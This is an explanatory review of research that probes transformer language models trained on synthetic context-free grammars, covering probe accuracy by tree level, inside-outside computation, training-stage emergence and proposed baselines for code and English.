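A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote such grammars and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the strings the grammars generate. In one grammar, symbol 13 can become "11 12" or "12 11 12". Further rules replace those symbols until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. The resulting strings are up to 729 digits long.

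These grammars are deliberately hard. A parser can read Python from left to right with little ambiguity, and a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank. In the digit strings these grammars generate, the same few digits can come from many different symbols, so a parser has to compare possible analyses of long stretches.

The models never saw the symbols above the digits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe on the last layer to name the symbol above each digit at every level of the tree. Its accuracy on their hardest grammar was:

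| Level | GPT-2 | GPT-2, relative positions | GPT-2, fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Third | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa, a masked model like BERT, does worst near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can fill in a hidden digit from the 20 or so around it, so it doesn't need the larger structure.

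In the GPT models, the vector at a phrase's last digit is enough to identify the phrase. Tokens at the ends of phrases also attend especially to the ends of adjacent phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li see this as a form of dynamic programming, which builds large phrases from smaller neighbouring ones. However, the model in the fixed-attention column averages earlier tokens over windows of set lengths, whatever the tokens are, and the probe recovers symbols from it just as well. Recovering a parse with a probe therefore doesn't show that attention computed it in the way they describe.

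### What a known grammar makes possible

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in English, so a model's remaining errors could come from the model or from the unpredictability of the language. With an artificial grammar, researchers can calculate the true probabilities and compare them with the model's predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li did this and found that the two were very close for their models.

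Researchers can also probe for uncertainty instead of a single tree. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained masked models on text generated from a probabilistic grammar of English. They proved that the inside–outside algorithm is optimal for predicting hidden words in such text. Their probes recovered approximate trees and the algorithm's probability that a given stretch of words forms a phrase, while a treebank has no such probabilities to compare a probe's output with.

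*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* uses the known grammar to explain a model's progress during training. Its grammar has eight symbols at each level, and each symbol expands into two or three others. The model must predict the last token of a string. At first it uses only the two tokens before it, and it can't tell whether both belong to a rule with three parts or only the nearer one belongs to a rule with two. The paper calculates the loss that this confusion should cause:

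```
v = 8 symbols, f = 1/4 of possible combinations allowed

rule size known       ln(vf)                  = 0.69
rule size unknown     ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2   = 1.21
```

During training, the loss levels off near the higher value, then falls towards the lower one. As it falls, a linear probe begins to find the hidden symbol above the preceding group of tokens, which the model needs to determine the size of the rule. Later drops coincide with the probe finding symbols higher in the tree. The highest symbol becomes readable around the middle layer, and the remaining layers improve the prediction. Memorisation can't explain this, because the grammar produces about 10¹⁶ strings of the type used for testing, and only about one in 8,000 training examples is of that type.

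These probes classify symbols rather than measure distances, so they do not show whether the models arrange their vectors like a Pythagorean embedding. The grammars also have no meaning and a fixed number of levels. Allen-Zhu and Li say they do not claim their results cover all context-free grammars, let alone English.

### Better baselines for code

Code marks its structure much more explicitly than English does. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) cites earlier work showing that much of the predictability of code comes from syntax tokens such as brackets and keywords. Shen and colleagues found that CuBERT did better than simple rules on Java when the semicolon ending a statement counted as part of the answer, and worse when it didn't.

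A probe of a code model should beat a baseline that uses no grammar, only bracket counts, indentation and keywords. This baseline would find many blocks and argument lists, but it could not distinguish the trees of `y = a * b + c` and `y = a + b * c`, which have no brackets, so such expressions should be scored separately. Renaming every variable would be the code version of the Jabberwocky test, which replaces words with nonsense words. Code has the advantage that a parser can confirm that the tree has not changed.

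The work on artificial grammars suggests an experiment on English. If left-to-right models store information about a phrase in the vector of its last token, an ordinary structural probe may use the wrong vectors. In "The dog near the cat barked", the vector for "dog" contains nothing about "near the cat" because those words come later, but the vector for "cat" can represent the whole phrase "the dog near the cat". A probe that also used the vector at the end of each phrase might recover more of the tree from a model like Llama. An untrained Llama would have to gain less from the same change for the improvement to reflect what the model learned.
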